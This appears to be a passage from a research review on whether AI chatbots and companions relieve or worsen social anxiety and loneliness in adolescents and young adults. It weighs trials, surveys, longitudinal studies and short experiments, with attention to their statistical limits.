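The study had no control group, so it can't be known whether the students would have improved anyway. Their average social anxiety score was 25.3 at the start, compared with 19.2 in an earlier sample of Korean students, and people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever they do in between. After chatting with Luda, the students also reported fewer positive feelings as well as fewer negative ones. One possible explanation is that people answer the same questionnaire less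 emphatically each time they see it, which could also have lowered the students' anxiety scores.

The students liked Luda's empathy and constant availability, but 54 complained that it forgot what they had told it, and 13 that it messaged them too often. Kim, Lee and colleagues did not measure whether students spent more or less time with people during the four weeks. A fall in anxiety could mean that they had become more comfortable around people, or only that they had spent less time in situations that made them anxious.

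A Swedish trial by Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues shows how much difference a control group can make. In April 2025 they recruited 102 adults with social anxiety disorder and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of AI therapy or a waiting list. The therapy lasted four weeks and took place on patients' phones. One kind was cognitive behavioural therapy, including exposure. The other was psychodynamic, meaning it helped people notice hidden feelings and recurring patterns in their relationships. Both used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a second AI agent checked each reply against the treatment plan before the patient saw it.

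People in both therapy groups improved by more than 0.7 standard deviations, but those on the waiting list, who received no treatment, improved by 0.54. At the end of the four weeks, neither therapy was significantly better than waiting. A month later, the psychodynamic version was significantly better than waiting, by 0.65 standard deviations, but the cognitive behavioural version's 0.51 advantage was not significant. With about 34 people in each group, the trial could easily miss a moderate benefit. The researchers also don't know how much participants used the assistant, because they designed the app so that nobody could read the conversations.

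Measured in standard deviations, the people on the waiting list improved more than three times as much as the Korean students did with Luda. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the people on the waiting list had a clinical disorder and thus more room to improve. Still, a fall of 0.15 can easily happen without any chatbot.

The Swedish assistants also differed from a companion such as Luda, which mostly keeps the user company, in that they set exercises and pushed people to reflect. Structured therapy did not clearly work better than a waiting list over four weeks, so there is little reason to expect more from casual chat, though a larger trial might show a benefit from either.

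Larger reviews cover anxiety in general, and they disagree. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combined 18 studies of adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.37 standard deviations more than control conditions did. The results varied widely, so the average may not describe any particular chatbot well. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined eight studies of these chatbots, with 1,161 participants, and found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). Neither result shows whether people became less afraid of being judged.

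### Students who felt supported by AI

The clearest sign that chatbots might entrench social anxiety comes from an observational longitudinal study. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Jiangnan Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students, with an average age of 19, three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. All had recently used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. They reported how supported they felt when using it, for example whether they felt cared for.

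In both eight-week intervals, students who felt more supported by AI at the start were more anxious about social interaction at the end, even after Hu adjusted for their earlier anxiety, loneliness and depression and for support from other people. The effect was small. A student one standard deviation above average in felt support scored about two points higher on an 80-point anxiety scale.

This seems to conflict with the study of Chinese adolescents in which dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health. Both results could be right, though, because support and dependence are different things, as are general and social anxiety.

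Hu did not measure how often students met other people, so does not conclude that AI kept them from practising. A more demanding analysis, meant to separate lasting differences between students from changes within each student, did not produce a stable result. The pattern could therefore come from students who are always somewhat anxious and always somewhat fond of AI. Hu also recruited whole classes but did not record which class each student was in. Since classmates tend to resemble one another, the results may look more certain than they are.

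Average social anxiety across all the students fell by seven points between the first two questionnaires, perhaps because they had settled into the semester. That was more than three times the difference associated with feeling supported by AI. The link between feeling supported by AI and later anxiety was also weaker among students who began the semester with strong support from family and friends. Shen and colleagues found something similar among adults. In people who felt well supported by others, social anxiety was associated with slightly less dependence on chatbots.

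## Are young people who turn to AI lonelier, and is loneliness rising?

Young people who turn to AI for company or emotional support are lonelier on average than those who do not. Loneliness among adolescents has also risen in several countries, but most of the measured rise came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so today's chatbots cannot have started it. The few repeated measurements since then show no clear trend. In a survey of nearly 40,000 Canadian students, those who used AI for emotional support were twice as likely as others to have serious emotional problems. Much of that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for loneliness and other factors.

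### Two decades of measurements

To show a trend, researchers need to ask similar groups of young people the same question over many years. Zoellner, Erhart and colleagues (2025) did this for Germany in *Two decades of loneliness among children and adolescents*, using two national studies in which 11- to 17-year-olds answered the question "Have you felt lonely?" about the past week. They also summarise trends in other countries, and *The cohort trends of social connectedness in secondary school students in Finland* adds later results for Finland.

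| Where | Who answered | Years | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in PISA, the OECD's international student assessment | 15-year-old students | 2000–2018 | Almost doubled, rising steeply after 2012 |
| Denmark | Adolescents | 1991–2014 | Rose |
| Finland | Adolescents | 2006–2018 | Rose from 11% to 15% |
| Finland | Secondary school students | 2017–2021 | Rose, most consistently among girls |
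| United Kingdom | Adolescents | 2006–2014 | Stayed at 8.2% |
| Norway | Adolescents | 2014–2021 | Rose steadily, with no extra jump in the pandemic |
| Germany | Ages 11–17 | 2022–2024 | 22.3%, then 17.2%, then 20.5% |

Only the German figures extend past 2022. In most of these years, between 700 and 900 young people answered, so each figure could be off by about three points by chance, and the rise from 2023 to 2024 may not be real. On a stricter questionnaire about the past twelve months, 8.2% were lonely in both years.

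The earlier level of loneliness among German adolescents is also uncertain. In the first wave of the older study, between 2003 and 2006, 15.5% had felt lonely in the past week, compared with 9.5% in the follow-up a year later. The increase up to 2024 is either 5 or 11 percentage points, depending on which figure is the starting point. The newer study also recruited families through an online panel, while the older one drew on a national health survey and at first used paper questionnaires and telephone interviews.

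Levels of loneliness from different surveys are even less comparable. *The Co-occurrence of Loneliness and Nicotine Use Among German Adolescents* reported that 31.5% of 23,009 school pupils were lonely in the winter of 2023–24. Zoellner and colleagues' two measures gave 17.2% and 8.2% for German adolescents in the autumn of 2023. The three figures are based on different questions and different thresholds for counting someone as lonely. Comparing the 8.2% with the 31.5% could therefore give the false impression that loneliness almost quadrupled within a few months.

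People also often cite single-year surveys as evidence that loneliness is rising. *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study* (Parker, 2026) describes a survey of 7,997 adults held between November 2023 and February 2024. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 24 felt lonely, compared with about 30% of those aged 55 or older. Today's young adults may be a lonelier generation, or people may usually be lonelier at 20, when many leave home and lose touch with school friends, than at 60.

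### Loneliness and life satisfaction

News reports often use falling life satisfaction as evidence of rising loneliness. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) compares how people rated their lives, from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible), in 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. The average rating among under-25s fell by 0.86 points in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but rose in 85 of the 136 countries with data.

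Life satisfaction rose in most of the world, but PISA found that loneliness rose too, although it covers different years and fewer countries. Both can rise because a life rating also reflects such things as money, health and prospects. A girl whose family has just escaped poverty may rate her life more highly and still have nobody to sit with at lunch.

School belonging is another common substitute for a measure of loneliness. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results* reports that 76% of students in OECD countries feel they belong at school. Belonging is closer to loneliness than life satisfaction is, but a student can feel part of a school and still lack a close friend.

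### What the dates rule out

Chatbots did not start the rise in youth loneliness. The steep increase in PISA began after 2012, ten years before ChatGPT and five before Replika. The Danish, Finnish and Norwegian increases were also under way before 2022. The highest of the three recent German figures comes from September and October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release.

Chatbots could still have increased or eased loneliness since then without a noticeable change in national figures. If 13.1% of German adolescents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2024, the same share as among young Americans, and this had made each of them 10 percentage points more likely to feel lonely, the national figure would have risen by 1.3 points. A survey with a three-point margin of error could easily miss that. According to AJMC (2026), a health care news site, only 5.8% of the young Americans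 who asked chatbots for such advice in 2025 did so daily or almost daily. That is about 1% of the age group, so even serious harm to these users would barely change a national average.

More hopeful statistics have the same problem. The Jed Foundation points to American survey data in which depression, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts declined among many groups of teenagers and young adults from 2021 to 2024, as chatbots spread. Chatbots are therefore unlikely to have caused a large wave of depression in those years. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and the return to normal life could have hidden a smaller harm.

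The order of events fits the social compensation hypothesis, in which loneliness comes before AI use. But national trends cannot show whether the lonely teenagers were the ones who took up chatbots. Researchers have to measure loneliness and AI use in the same people to find that out.

### Nearly 40,000 students in Ontario

The largest such study of school pupils, published by Kamilla Bonnesen and colleagues in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2026, surveyed 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 (aged roughly 9 to 18) in four Ontario school boards. The students filled in anonymous questionnaires at school between May 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 8,408 (21%) had used a chatbot for emotional support or for advice on a relationship, such as one with a friend or relative. The University of Ottawa summarises the results in *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*.

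Among these users, 57.7% had emotional problems at a clinical level, compared with 29.2% of students who had never used AI in this way. "Clinical" here means scoring above a validated threshold on a questionnaire, not having a diagnosis. The users also reported more loneliness and a weaker sense of mattering, the feeling that one is important to other people.

These percentages amount to about 4,850 users and 9,150 other students with serious emotional problems. The problems were twice as common among users, but about two-thirds of the students who had them did not use AI for emotional support, so a school that looked for troubled students only among users would miss most of them.

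### How "twice as common" becomes "26% more common"

Clinical-level problems were 1.98 times as common among users as among other students (57.7 divided by 29.2), but only 1.26 times as common after adjustment for demographic characteristics, loneliness, mattering and the use of AI for schoolwork. An invented example, adjusting for loneliness alone, illustrates the drop. Suppose that 62% of users but only 28% of other students are lonely, and that emotional problems are distributed as follows.

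| Students | Users with emotional problems | Others with emotional problems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 82% | 65% | 1.26 |
| Not lonely | 19% | 15% | 1.27 |
| All | 58% | 29% | 2.0 |

Within each of the first two rows, users are only about a quarter more likely than others to have emotional problems. The ratio for all students is much larger because most users belong to the lonely group, where such problems are common whether or not people use AI. Adjustment compares students within rows. Bonnesen and colleagues adjusted for several characteristics at once, and also accounted for the tendency of students at the same school to resemble one another.

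As a rough estimate, if the other students' rate stayed at 29.2%, a rate 26% higher would be 37%, and the gap would shrink from more than 28 percentage points to fewer than 8.

A teacher who learns that a boy has been confiding in ChatGPT usually doesn't know how lonely he is, so the raw ratio is the better guide to whether she should ask how he is doing. The adjusted ratio is more relevant to whether AI use is a sign of distress even after accounting for loneliness, and it suggests that AI use is a fairly weak sign.

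Neither ratio measures how much harm chatbots do. If loneliness makes students more likely both to use chatbots and to become depressed, the raw ratio exaggerates any harm. If chatbots make students depressed by making them lonelier, the ratio adjusted for loneliness misses some of the harm. Loneliness and emotional problems are also hard to separate. In the eight-country survey of adults that Parker describes, lonely people had almost three times the odds of screening positive for depression and nearly four times for anxiety.

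Students who used AI more for schoolwork also tended to have more emotional problems, according to Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids*. Help with an essay seems unlikely to make someone depressed. Perhaps unhappy students have trouble concentrating and so rely more on AI to finish their homework.

### Daily users of any AI

A survey of American children supports this idea. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media (2026) in March 2026. Of the children who had a hard time staying focused on school assignments, 56% used AI for schoolwork at least once a week, compared with 45% of the others.

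The census also shows a link between loneliness and how often children use AI.

| How often the child uses any AI | Lonely at least some of the time |
|---|---|
| Daily | 54% |
| Weekly | 47% |
| Monthly | 44% |
| Less than once a month, or never | 33% |

The 21-point difference between daily users (about 290 people) and the last group (325) is too large to put down to chance, but the three-point difference between weekly and monthly users could be random.

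Age may account for some of the 21 points, because teenagers use AI more than younger children and tend to be lonelier. Roughly a third of the daily users were aged 9 to 12, compared with more than half of those who rarely or never used AI. But even if the loneliness rate were 15 points higher among teenagers than among younger children, age would account for only about four of the 21 points.

These figures cover any kind of AI, not only companions. The definition given to the children included search summaries, image generators and writing assistants, so a child who reads Google's AI summaries every day would count as a daily user. The table therefore cannot show that children who talk to companions are lonelier. The figures could equally reflect long hours online, or evenings alone that leave more time for screens.

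Other questions in the census asked about uses of AI that are closer to companionship. Among the children who used AI, 45% of those who were lonely at least sometimes had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who were hardly ever or never lonely. The gap was similar between children who found it hard to make friends (48%) and those who did not find it hard at all (31%). Lonely children were also more likely to have practised conversations or social skills with AI (46% against 36%), which is consistent with hoping to get on better with people.

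About 46% of all the children who used AI were lonely at least sometimes. Combined with the percentages above, this gives a rough estimate of 55% among those who had discussed their feelings with AI and 40% among those who had not. This 15-point gap is no larger than the gap between daily and rare users of any AI, so loneliness seems to be linked to heavy AI use in general as well as to using AI for comfort.

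Of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 25% (about 95 children, or 8% of the whole sample) said it sometimes understood them better than most people did. The word "sometimes" makes this a weak form of preference, since a 13-year-old could agree after one good conversation with AI during a bad week with her parents.

### Students in schools that work with the Jed Foundation

The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. In the preliminary results, four in five students used some type of AI. Nearly a third used it for advice on relationships or solving problems, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship. Nearly three in five had used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely.

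The last two figures are far apart because they measure different things. A girl who is stressed about a test and asks ChatGPT to explain quadratic equations has used AI when stressed, but not for companionship. The larger figure is therefore a poor measure of how many students look to AI for comfort.

Other published versions give different figures. In October, The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reported that "more than half" of students use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 90% of the students had used a chatbot, and that nearly two-thirds had used one for schoolwork and also either as a companion or when distressed. The Jed Foundation's earlier figures are lower, perhaps because it later analysed more data or grouped the answers differently.

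The students who used AI for emotional support, help solving problems or companionship, or when upset, were lonelier than the others. They also had poorer mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The preliminary results do not include the size of these differences. Some of the suicidal thoughts may have come before the students first used a chatbot.

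The students all came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the charity's own programmes. A school may join because its students are struggling or because its staff already take mental health seriously, so the percentages may not hold for American students in general. This matters less for the link with loneliness, which comes from comparing students within the same group of schools.

In an American survey, middle school students were more likely than high school students to use AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, although high school students used AI more overall. In Ontario, older students were slightly more likely to use AI for help with feelings and relationships. The findings may differ because the American question covered any use during a bad mood.

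### Students and young adults

Herbener and Damholdt surveyed Danish high-school students and found that the minority who turned to chatbots for friendly or supportive conversation were lonelier than students who did not use chatbots. Such conversation is closer to companionship than the use measured in the Ontario study, which counted even a single request for advice about a quarrel. Gallup's 16-country study found the same link among young people who used AI as a companion.

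Among young adults, the purpose of use seems to matter more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study in which young adults who used AI for social and emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it for learning and exploration were less depressed, anxious and lonely. Emotional use was linked to loneliness among young men but not young women. A study of Chinese college students similarly linked depression to using AI for companionship but not for learning.

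This seems to contradict the Ontario finding that heavier use for schoolwork went with more emotional problems, but the studies measured different things. A 22-year-old who explores new subjects with AI out of curiosity and a 14-year-old who needs it to finish every assignment would both count as using AI for learning, but the first may be happier than average and the second less happy.

Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports on a University of Bath study in which British students with the lowest wellbeing were more likely to rely on chatbots. Low wellbeing also covers problems other than loneliness, such as worry about money or exams.

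### Why lonely people and AI might go together

In all of these studies, young people who turned to AI for comfort or company were on average worse off in at least one respect, usually loneliness, depression or anxiety. The difference in loneliness was moderate in the studies that reported its size. Nearly half of the daily users in the American census were hardly ever or never lonely, and a third of those who rarely or never used AI were lonely at least some of the time. How often a teenager uses AI is therefore a poor indicator of whether they are lonely.

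Common Sense Media offers two explanations for its results. Lonely or unhappy young people may go to AI for support, or too much reliance on AI may displace healthy ways of coping. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that its data could not show which comes first. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the survey, thinks the link may run both ways. To check this, researchers would need to follow the same young people over time.

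A troubled home or school life could also cause both loneliness and AI use. MindSite News reports that 9% of the young AI users in the Surgo Health survey belonged to a group the company calls "emotionally entangled superusers". They were more likely to have been bullied, to feel put down by their parents or to have experienced violence at home. Any of these could make a teenager lonely and also make a chatbot seem safer than a person. The Ontario study does not report adjusting for bullying or violence at home, so they could account for some of the 26% that remained.

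Differences in how openly people answer questionnaires may also contribute to the link between loneliness and AI use. A boy who is willing to tick "I often feel lonely" is probably also more willing to admit that he talks to a chatbot about his feelings. Another boy may hide both. Their answers would then suggest a link even if the two boys were equally lonely and used AI equally.

Researchers at the Rithm Project, an American organisation concerned with young people's relationships in the age of AI, question whether isolation is the main problem. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that they identified a group they call "Private Processors", who use AI in place of people because they feel unable to bring their problems to those around them. A 24-year-old man in the study went back to AI after a break because he thought people were tired of hearing him complain about the same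 thing. Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on the report, concluded that "the driver of risky AI use is not necessarily isolation".

The 24-year-old could still have been lonely without being isolated. He had people to talk to, and they had listened to him more than once. A survey of how many friends he had would have shown nothing wrong, but asking whether he could turn to them with a problem might have shown why he went back to the chatbot.

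## Does loneliness come first, or does the AI companion?

Loneliness seems to come first more often than not. In studies that follow the same people for months, those who feel lonelier tend to use chatbots more for company later. The evidence that this use makes people lonelier is weaker. A 12-month study of adults found this effect on one measure of loneliness but not another, and a study of Chinese students found signs of both relief and harm. Very few researchers have followed anyone under 18.

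### Comparing people, or comparing a person with herself

To test whether AI use leads to loneliness, researchers usually take people who were equally lonely at the start and check whether those who used AI more were lonelier at the end. This can go wrong when people differ in lasting ways. Suppose Sara, 17, nearly always rates her loneliness at 7 out of 10 and chats with an AI companion four evenings a week, while her classmate Ben is always at 4 and never chats. Sara has just had good news when she takes the January survey, so she answers 4. In May she is back at 7. Researchers would treat the two as equally lonely in January, so Sara's chatting would appear to have added three points of loneliness, even though neither student's usual loneliness or chatting habits had changed.

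The remedy is to compare Sara with herself. If researchers question her at least three times, they can estimate how lonely she usually is and how much she usually chats. They can then check whether she is lonelier than usual after chatting more than usual. This rules out false links caused by her temperament, her family and anything else about her that stays the same, but not those caused by events during the study. If her best friend moves away in March, Sara may chat more in April and feel lonelier in May, and the chatting will look like the cause.

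### Twelve months with 2,149 adults

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested whether loneliness predicts turning to AI for companionship and whether turning to AI predicts loneliness. They surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom, their average age was 40, and only 979 answered all four surveys.

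In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months. These purposes included regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions, so someone who had asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could count as a social user. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time. Participants also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt from other people, and a broader set of questions about how socially connected they were.

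| Measure | Did lonelier people use chatbots more four months later? | Were people who used chatbots more lonelier four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

Both measures therefore support the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but only one supports the idea that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn's abstract reports the direction of these links but not their size, and in a sample this large, a statistically significant link can be too small for any one person to notice. Average social use of chatbots did not change significantly over the year. It would probably have risen if loneliness and chatbot use strongly reinforced each other in many people, so any such spiral is likely to be weak or limited to a few.

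In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains why the measures disagree. Feelings of emotional isolation come and go, while a person's sense of social connection is closer to a stable trait. If someone's score hardly changes in four months, there is little change that chatbot use could have caused. She expects any changes to be "relatively subtle" and to appear in feelings of isolation before they appear in someone's view of their whole social life.

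The two measures may also pick up different things. A woman who tells a chatbot about her marriage instead of telling her sister still has a sister who would help her, so she may rate her social connection as highly as before. But her sister no longer knows what is going on in her life, and she may feel lonelier.

The finding on isolation may also be a fluke. Isolation was measured with one question, so a hasty answer could not be averaged out as it would be in a longer questionnaire. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory, meaning they did not set out to test a prediction made in advance, and they ask readers not to draw strong conclusions. The broader measure showed no significant link, but there could still be an effect too small or too slow for a one-year study to detect.

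Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as a move, a break-up or becoming a parent. People who had been through one did not go on to use chatbots more, so it is less likely that such an event explains both the loneliness and the use. But the list would not have included everything that can make someone lonely, such as falling out with a colleague.

### Character.AI users after a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points towards displacement, but its design is weaker than it looks. It surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Half of those 439 were 26 or younger, so the sample is closer in age to emerging adults than Folk and Dunn's.

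The researchers measured how much the chatbots were part of people's daily lives, whether people used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. The outcome was a broad measure of wellbeing, with one item on loneliness and others on life satisfaction, mood, belonging and support from other people.

Use of Character.AI at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later (β = −0.03 for intensity of use). Zhang and colleagues emphasise an indirect link through later use. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive users at that point had lower wellbeing. This indirect link was also −0.03 standard deviations.

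At the second survey, time with other people accounted for part of the link between use and wellbeing. Intensive users spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (β = 0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two coefficients gives wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of use. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that companions displace human contact.

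However, they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it fell after people took up Character.AI. A man whose friends had moved away might see people less, use the app more and be less happy, and his answers would fit the same pattern. They tested whether use predicted later wellbeing, adjusting for how happy people were at the start, but not whether unhappy people went on to use the app more, so they could find evidence only that use comes first.

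Zhang and colleagues also ran only two surveys, too few to estimate each person's usual level of use and wellbeing, so the problem in the Sara and Ben example applies to their study. Of the original participants, 63% did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. At the start, those who returned were less happy and used the app less intensively than those who did not. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically, but could not correct for differences they did not measure.

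The clearest finding is that use shifted toward companionship. In both surveys, participants described their relationship with the chatbots in a few words, and the researchers used a language model to classify the answers. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, 173 gave an answer classed as companionship in the first survey and 217 did in the second. People who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later (β = 0.32), even after adjustment for how many were already doing so. Some users therefore seem to drift into companionship without having come for it. Others lost interest, and 108 of the 439 who took the second survey had stopped using the chatbots altogether.

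### Reddit posts before and after Replika

Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland avoided the problem of people dropping out by studying existing Reddit posts. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, they collected the public posts of nearly 2,000 active Replika users. They compared the language each person used in the year before first mentioning the companion with the language they used in the year after.

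People's posts can change over two years for many reasons, so the researchers also followed similar Reddit users as comparison groups. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 in every 1,000 posts by Replika users showed signs of loneliness before they mentioned the app and 16 did afterwards. If the rate among comparison users rose from 10 to 12 over the same period, 2 of the 6 additional posts probably reflect something that affected everyone. The other 4 are the estimated increase associated with Replika.

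The researchers found that Replika users' posts were increasingly about their relationships, but contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts. The university's account does not give the size of the differences. According to the university, the study is one of the first causal examinations of companions' long-term effects on mental health.

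That is a strong claim, because nobody assigned these people to use Replika. The comparison accounts for anything that affected both groups and anything about the users that stayed the same, but not for an event that led someone to Replika. A widower who installs the app a month after his wife's death will write sadder posts in the following year than in the year before, with or without a chatbot, while similar users who were not bereaved would show no such change. People may also have used Replika for some time before they mentioned it, or become more willing to write about loneliness after meeting others who talked about theirs.

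The researchers interviewed 18 active users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to one in a period of loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown. This suggests that such events play a part in why people start using companions. Many came to use the companion to open up and seek reassurance. Some practised difficult conversations with it, for example before talking to a supervisor at work.

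The researchers also saw a drawback. Talayeh Aledavood, one of them, argues that a companion's unconditional support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", because people are unpredictable and take effort. "Over time, people stop reaching out," she says. This is a plausible account of how companions could displace human relationships, but it is her interpretation of a small number of interviews. All of the interviewees were still using a companion, so the study included no one who had given one up because it no longer helped or because they had found company elsewhere.

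### Students and school pupils

Hu's semester-long survey of Chinese college students, whose average age was 19, is the longitudinal study of loneliness with participants closest in age to adolescents. Students who felt more supported by AI in the middle of the semester were less lonely at the end of it than others who had been equally lonely, anxious and depressed. But feeling supported by AI was also indirectly linked to more loneliness. Students who felt supported became slightly more socially anxious, as the section on social anxiety described, and more socially anxious students were lonelier eight weeks later.

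The balance of these effects seems to depend on how much support students have from other people. Among students who began the semester with strong support from family and friends, feeling supported by AI was associated with less loneliness later. Lonely students may well turn to chatbots to make up for missing friends, but in this study the link was not significant among those with little support. As with social anxiety, the pattern may partly reflect lasting differences between students.

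Hu's finding does not contradict Folk and Dunn's. Feeling supported by a chatbot is different from using one often, and a person who talks to one every night may get little comfort from it. The studies also cover different intervals, eight weeks and four months. A companion could ease someone's loneliness for a few weeks and still leave them lonelier after a year.

Evidence on minors is much thinner. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, the September 2026 review, calls longitudinal evidence in this age group "especially limited." It describes one study of Chinese adolescents, mentioned earlier, in which anxiety and depression preceded dependence on AI but not the reverse. The distressed adolescents became more dependent largely because they used AI to escape their feelings and find connection. This fits social compensation, though the study measured distress,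 not loneliness.

According to the University of North Carolina's *Psychology researcher talks about teens and generative AI* (2025), the psychologist Anne Maheux and her colleagues there were launching a longitudinal study of how digital risks affect different children. The study's results, size and survey intervals are not yet public. In the team's pilot data, a fifth of children aged 10 to 12 and 42% of those aged 13 or 14 used generative AI on their own mobile devices. These figures leave out computers and shared devices, so the true shares are probably higher.

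Maheux suspects that pupils who are lonely at school and turn to a chatbot for friendship or romance will fare worse than those who use one to learn, a prediction the study could test. Her pilot data came from the devices themselves, so they don't depend on what children remember or are willing to admit. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that she wants future research to combine such records with young people's own accounts, to find out whether vulnerable young people seek out AI or AI adds to their problems later.

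AJMC's *Increased Social Media Use Linked to Rising Depressive Symptoms in Early Adolescents* (2025) describes a similar American study of social media, in which young adolescents who increased their use had more depressive symptoms a year later. Depressive symptoms did not appear to lead to greater use. The order was reversed in the Chinese study of AI, perhaps because the two technologies work differently or because results vary with the country, the age group and what the researchers measured.

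### Do findings in adults hold for adolescents?

The finding that loneliness leads to chatbot use probably holds for adolescents as well as adults. Folk and Dunn found it on both of their measures in four countries, and among the Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression similarly came first. The cross-sectional links between loneliness and using AI for comfort among schoolchildren, including those in Ontario, are also consistent with lonely pupils seeking out chatbots, but they fit other explanations too.

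The reverse finding, that companion use increases loneliness, is much less certain to apply to adolescents. Even among adults, the evidence for it is one question in an exploratory study, a small association among Character.AI users, and the Reddit posts. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant overall effect on loneliness. Adolescents might be affected more than adults, or less.

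There are good reasons to expect a stronger effect in adolescents. They are more sensitive to their standing among their peers, and the parts of the brain involved in self-control are still maturing, so they may find it harder to stop using a companion. Maheux considers those aged 10 to 14 the most vulnerable to online risks in general, because they are independent enough to get around their parents' limits but often cannot yet cope with what they find. If an adult's sense of connection is hard to shift because it is a stable trait, as Dunn proposes to explain her results, a 13-year-old's may be easier to shift, since friendships form and break up quickly at that age.

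Other differences could protect adolescents. Most have to go to school, where they spend hours with other people whether or not they use a companion. Adults who live alone and work from home have no such minimum of contact, so companions could displace much more of their time with people. Most adolescents also live with someone who may notice if they stop seeing friends. Among the Character.AI users, older participants were slightly more likely than younger ones to use the chatbots for companionship a year later (β = 0.12), but the youngest were 18, so the trend may not hold for adolescents.

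The adults in these studies also used companions without the limits that companies such as Character.AI now place on minors, so a study that began with 12-year-olds today would largely measure the effects of more restricted products.

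## Do AI companions relieve loneliness when this is tested in experiments?

Talking to an AI companion usually makes people feel less lonely for a short time, but experiments lasting two weeks or more have mostly found no lasting relief. In one experiment, 15 minutes with a chatbot made adults feel better by about as much as 15 minutes with another person. But when first-year students exchanged messages every day for two weeks, those who texted another student became less lonely, while those who texted a chatbot did no better than students who wrote one sentence a day about their lives. In a trial from November 2026, ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave it up for a day. The participants in these experiments were adults or university students.

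### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The first experiments to test this with modern companions came from Harvard Business School. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, recruited 601 adults through an online marketplace for small paid jobs and assigned each to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities: chatting with Jessie, a talkative companion built on GPT-3; chatting with Jessie while believing she was a person; chatting with another participant; watching YouTube; or sitting alone with their thoughts. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

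| How people spent the 15 minutes | Number of people | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with the companion, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points both for people who interacted with the AI companion and for those who interacted with a person. The fall for people who watched YouTube was not statistically significant, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

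The samples were too small to show that a chatbot is as good as a person or better than YouTube. Chance could easily produce the gap of less than four points between the chatbot and YouTube groups. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a question about the survey, although including them gave similar results. They also excluded 63% of the people told Jessie was human, because they did not believe it. Exclusions like these may be why the groups' loneliness differed by up to 11 points before the activities began.

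Before chatting, participants predicted how lonely and connected they would feel afterwards. Those who chatted with the AI felt less lonely than they had predicted, while those who chatted with a person predicted about right. This makes it less likely that people felt better only because they expected to.

To find out why the chatbot helped, De Freitas and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,381 adults and three chatbots built on GPT-4. The warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. A formal assistant, which would discuss most subjects but offered no emotional response, reduced it by 2.1 points. A third chatbot, which handled only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar, made no significant difference. Participants also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, meaning understood and taken seriously. The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot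 12.

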